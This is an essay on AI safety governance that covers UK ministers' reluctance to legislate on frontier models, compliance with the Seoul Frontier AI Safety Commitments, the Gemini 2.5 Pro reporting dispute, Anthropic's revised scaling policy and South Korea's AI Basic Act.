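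The closest thing to a law on frontier models is an amendment the government tabled on 19 October 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it far more broadly, as granting wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even on Smith's reading, a power to inspect would not require every developer to submit its models before release.

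The bill is also a recent example of how slowly law moves. The government announced it in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, but it had not passed by the end of November 2026. After the bill passes, the AI amendment will need secondary legislation and a consultation with industry before it has much effect.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has gone back to asking AI companies to act voluntarily. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He wants other governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a law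 on frontier models that day.

A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest explanation yet, saying it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a legal duty to have models tested independently before release because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones. Officials reportedly feared that AISI could also lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

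Donelan said that a law would come too late, whereas Reynolds thinks it could do harm whenever it came. His fear has some basis. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to new models, so ministers evidently didn't take that access for granted. But if Britain has to renegotiate its access three years after Bletchley, and avoid passing laws to keep it, the pledges had secured little.

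Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does this through the AI Act, which covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Nobody has tested how much a company would give up to stay in a smaller market, so it is unclear whether this would work for Britain alone.

### Companies that now ask for law

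Reynolds's position looks odder because the companies themselves were asking for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in the United States, which Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented as a reversal. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), OpenAI's list included independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release. Evaluation before release is close to the duty that Reynolds rejected.

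Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares Sunak's premise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that legislation "moves very slowly", and that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress can take to act. He admits that while the effects of AI were still hard to foresee, Anthropic and other safety advocates mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws, which he now thinks are not enough. Sunak treated the slowness of law as a reason to begin with something else, whereas Amodei now sees it as a reason to start legislating before the danger is obvious to everyone.

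His proposals became more specific in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The essay also lists steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily in the meantime, so he too would have promises come before law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cold reception outside Anthropic. Clark's suspicion of large companies that want to shape the rules also applies here.

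Most of these appeals were to Congress, and a company might welcome one American law but not want a separate one in every country where it does business. But InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), citing Wired, reports that in October 2026 representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic also urged British lawmakers to regulate AI. That makes it less likely that just having an AI law would drive them away from Britain, but it doesn't show whether they would accept one that let AISI delay a launch.

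## One set of promises for companies in many countries: South Korea's case and the results

Lee Jong-ho argued in May 2024 that companies in many countries should make the same promises because no country or company could make AI safe alone. Jonathan Reynolds gave much the same reason in 2026 for Britain not to pass a law.

In the UK government's press release of 21 May, South Korea's Lee said he was confident that the Seoul commitments would become "a best practice in the global AI industry ecosystem", and he hoped the companies would build networks with the AI Safety Institute. Sunak said the commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety".

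Neither of them explained in the release why it mattered to have so many countries represented, but there are two fairly obvious reasons. The first is that a model can do harm far from the country where it was built. South Korea's president, Yoon (2024), came close to this reason in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* when he said that digital space "transcends national borders" and so needs global norms. The second is that a company that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, so it will find a promise easier to keep if they have made the same one, provided the companies believe one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, in which one company's safety measures do less good if others don't adopt comparable ones.

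### Why Korea added innovation and inclusion

Korean ministers had their own reasons for hosting. At Bletchley, Lee said that governments must secure AI's safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology" (The Korea Times, 2023). A few days later, he told reporters in Seoul that Korea would do its utmost to become the centre of international discussions on AI norms (Asia Business Daily, *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*).

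Yoon opened the Seoul summit by saying that he wanted to widen the Bletchley agenda to include innovation and inclusivity. He meant open research that would provide a "new growth engine" for the world economy, and AI that would benefit people wherever they live and however much they earn. His government had paired safety with innovation before Bletchley, listing both among the five principles of its Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023. Sunak accepted the wider agenda. He and Yoon wrote a joint article before the summit on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

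Lee's statement in the joint release fits this view, since he called safety crucial for sustaining AI's recent progress and getting the most benefit from it. Sunak's argument had started from threats to national security and the need for a state to test models itself. Lee and Yoon both supported safety institutes, but neither asked for access to models before release in these statements.

Korea also had its own pledge, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Lee announced on 22 May. Its signatories included Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research, none of which had signed the frontier commitments. According to Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, the pledge covered co-operation with safety institutes and ways to identify AI-generated content. The pledge's text, in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), is based on the same three values as Yoon's speech.

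### The companies that Seoul added

No Chinese company or official and no Gulf company took part in the Bletchley testing session. Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from Korea all signed the Seoul commitments. The Emirati institute matters because it lets anyone download its language models, a policy its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated in the joint release. Aaron Bell had raised the problem of downloadable models with Clifford.

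Zhipu's signature gave the commitments only limited reach in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that Zhipu ranked third among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses, and that the creators of the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, have never signed.

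Companies from more countries had now made promises, but the group of governments working together on safety science had stayed the same. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries as the Bletchley testing statement, plus the EU. China and the Emirates are missing. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the governments only "note" the companies' commitments.

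### Who published a framework

Ten of the original 16 companies had published something by mid-February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded all 16 that month. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It required more than publication, and found that ten companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

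The count has barely changed since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks in December 2025, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which had signed the commitments late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same twelve, and its 2026 revision still used that number. The table sorts METR's list by country.

| Headquarters | Framework published | No framework |
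|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |

Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. This is a problem for the argument that the commitments are valuable because they cover companies in many countries, since companies outside the US have complied less.

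IBM and Samsung are debatable cases among the eight. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Some of the eight might also say that they no longer build frontier models. Inflection would have trouble using that to excuse its silence, because its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the joint release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris.

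### Whether outsiders can check the thresholds

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues carried out the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risks. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, and they scored only what companies had written down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless in practice. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

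The findings on thresholds are more useful than the totals. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

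A few thresholds are specific enough to check, at least for someone with access to the company's data. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months.

Google DeepMind and xAI have both made their thresholds vaguer. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially accelerating research, but now refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. xAI then released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and removed them from the final version that August. xAI could argue that the draft was not binding, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can remove it once a model has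 passed it.

The study also gives some support for a long list of signatories. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. G42 promises annual external audits and is the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. Naver plans to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, and gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. But Naver scored only 10% overall, and Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to act on them.

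### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the model "experimental", although anyone could use it for free. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had done safety tests and would publish the results at the full launch. On 16 April Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail and mentioned "third-party external testers", but did not name them.

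On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, objects to the late report and to Google's refusal to say whether AISI had tested the model. It asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside testers tested each model and when.

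Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It then told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. It also named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

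The accusation is stronger on the eighth paragraph than on the first. Google said that it had tested the model before release, as the first paragraph requires, and the duty to consider outside evaluations applies only "as appropriate", so PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims a breach only of that paragraph's spirit. The eighth paragraph, on disclosing what part governments play, sets no deadline, but Google had avoided the question for months, even when journalists asked directly, and it is hard to see how that kept the promise.

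The timing of AISI's access matters more for the British case than the missing paperwork. In 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had let AISI test a model before release. A year later, the company gave AISI access to one of the world's most capable models only after releasing it to the public. The Seoul commitments allow this as long as the company discloses it.

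The British government could have settled part of the dispute, because AISI is part of its technology department. When an MP or peer asked that July how well Google had complied, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected "all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements". Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), mentions AISI's discussions with developers and welcomes Google's latest framework but does not assess Google's compliance.

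Other companies besides Google also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the tool's safety report, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". By the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London.

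### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before most of the other signatories had a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in this policy to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what competitors do.

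Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite gave another reason, that some old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

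Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed less than the headlines suggested. In the previous version, Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. The new version adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, a process for external review and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

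The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, and Anthropic did so at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But the Seoul promise to stop when safeguards fall short has no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic would clearly break it by going ahead with a model whose safeguards it judged inadequate. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this, but it no longer promises in its own policy not to.

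Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has already broken its commitments. That charge applies more to the company's 2023 policy than to the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's reasoning damages the argument from breadth more than the change itself does. Its main competitors had all promised in Seoul to stop under similar conditions. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear pausing. It did have some grounds for doubt. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a rival could in good faith continue with a model that Anthropic would have stopped, and DeepSeek had made no promise at all.

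Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute gave failing overall grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, two of which had signed in Seoul.

### Korea's institute and law

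South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after Yoon promised one that would act as "a node of the global network". It is part of a state-funded electronics research institute. Like its British counterpart, it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

Unlike Britain, South Korea has since passed a general law on AI. The National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit and before the companies' frameworks were due. It had impeached Yoon twelve days earlier over his declaration of martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

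The part of the Act closest to the Seoul commitments is a set of duties for developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, which covers much of the first Seoul outcome. They must also report the results to the science ministry. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies share unpublished details with governments only "as appropriate". But the Act does not require developers to publish thresholds, stop work on a model that exceeds them, or let the institute test a model before release.

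The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea, and the larger ones without an office there must appoint a local representative. A single country can therefore impose duties on companies based elsewhere, which Lee's argument seemed to rule out and Reynolds later doubted. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. Few companies would leave Korea over such a fine, so the Act isn't evidence of how they would respond to a law that let a government delay a launch.
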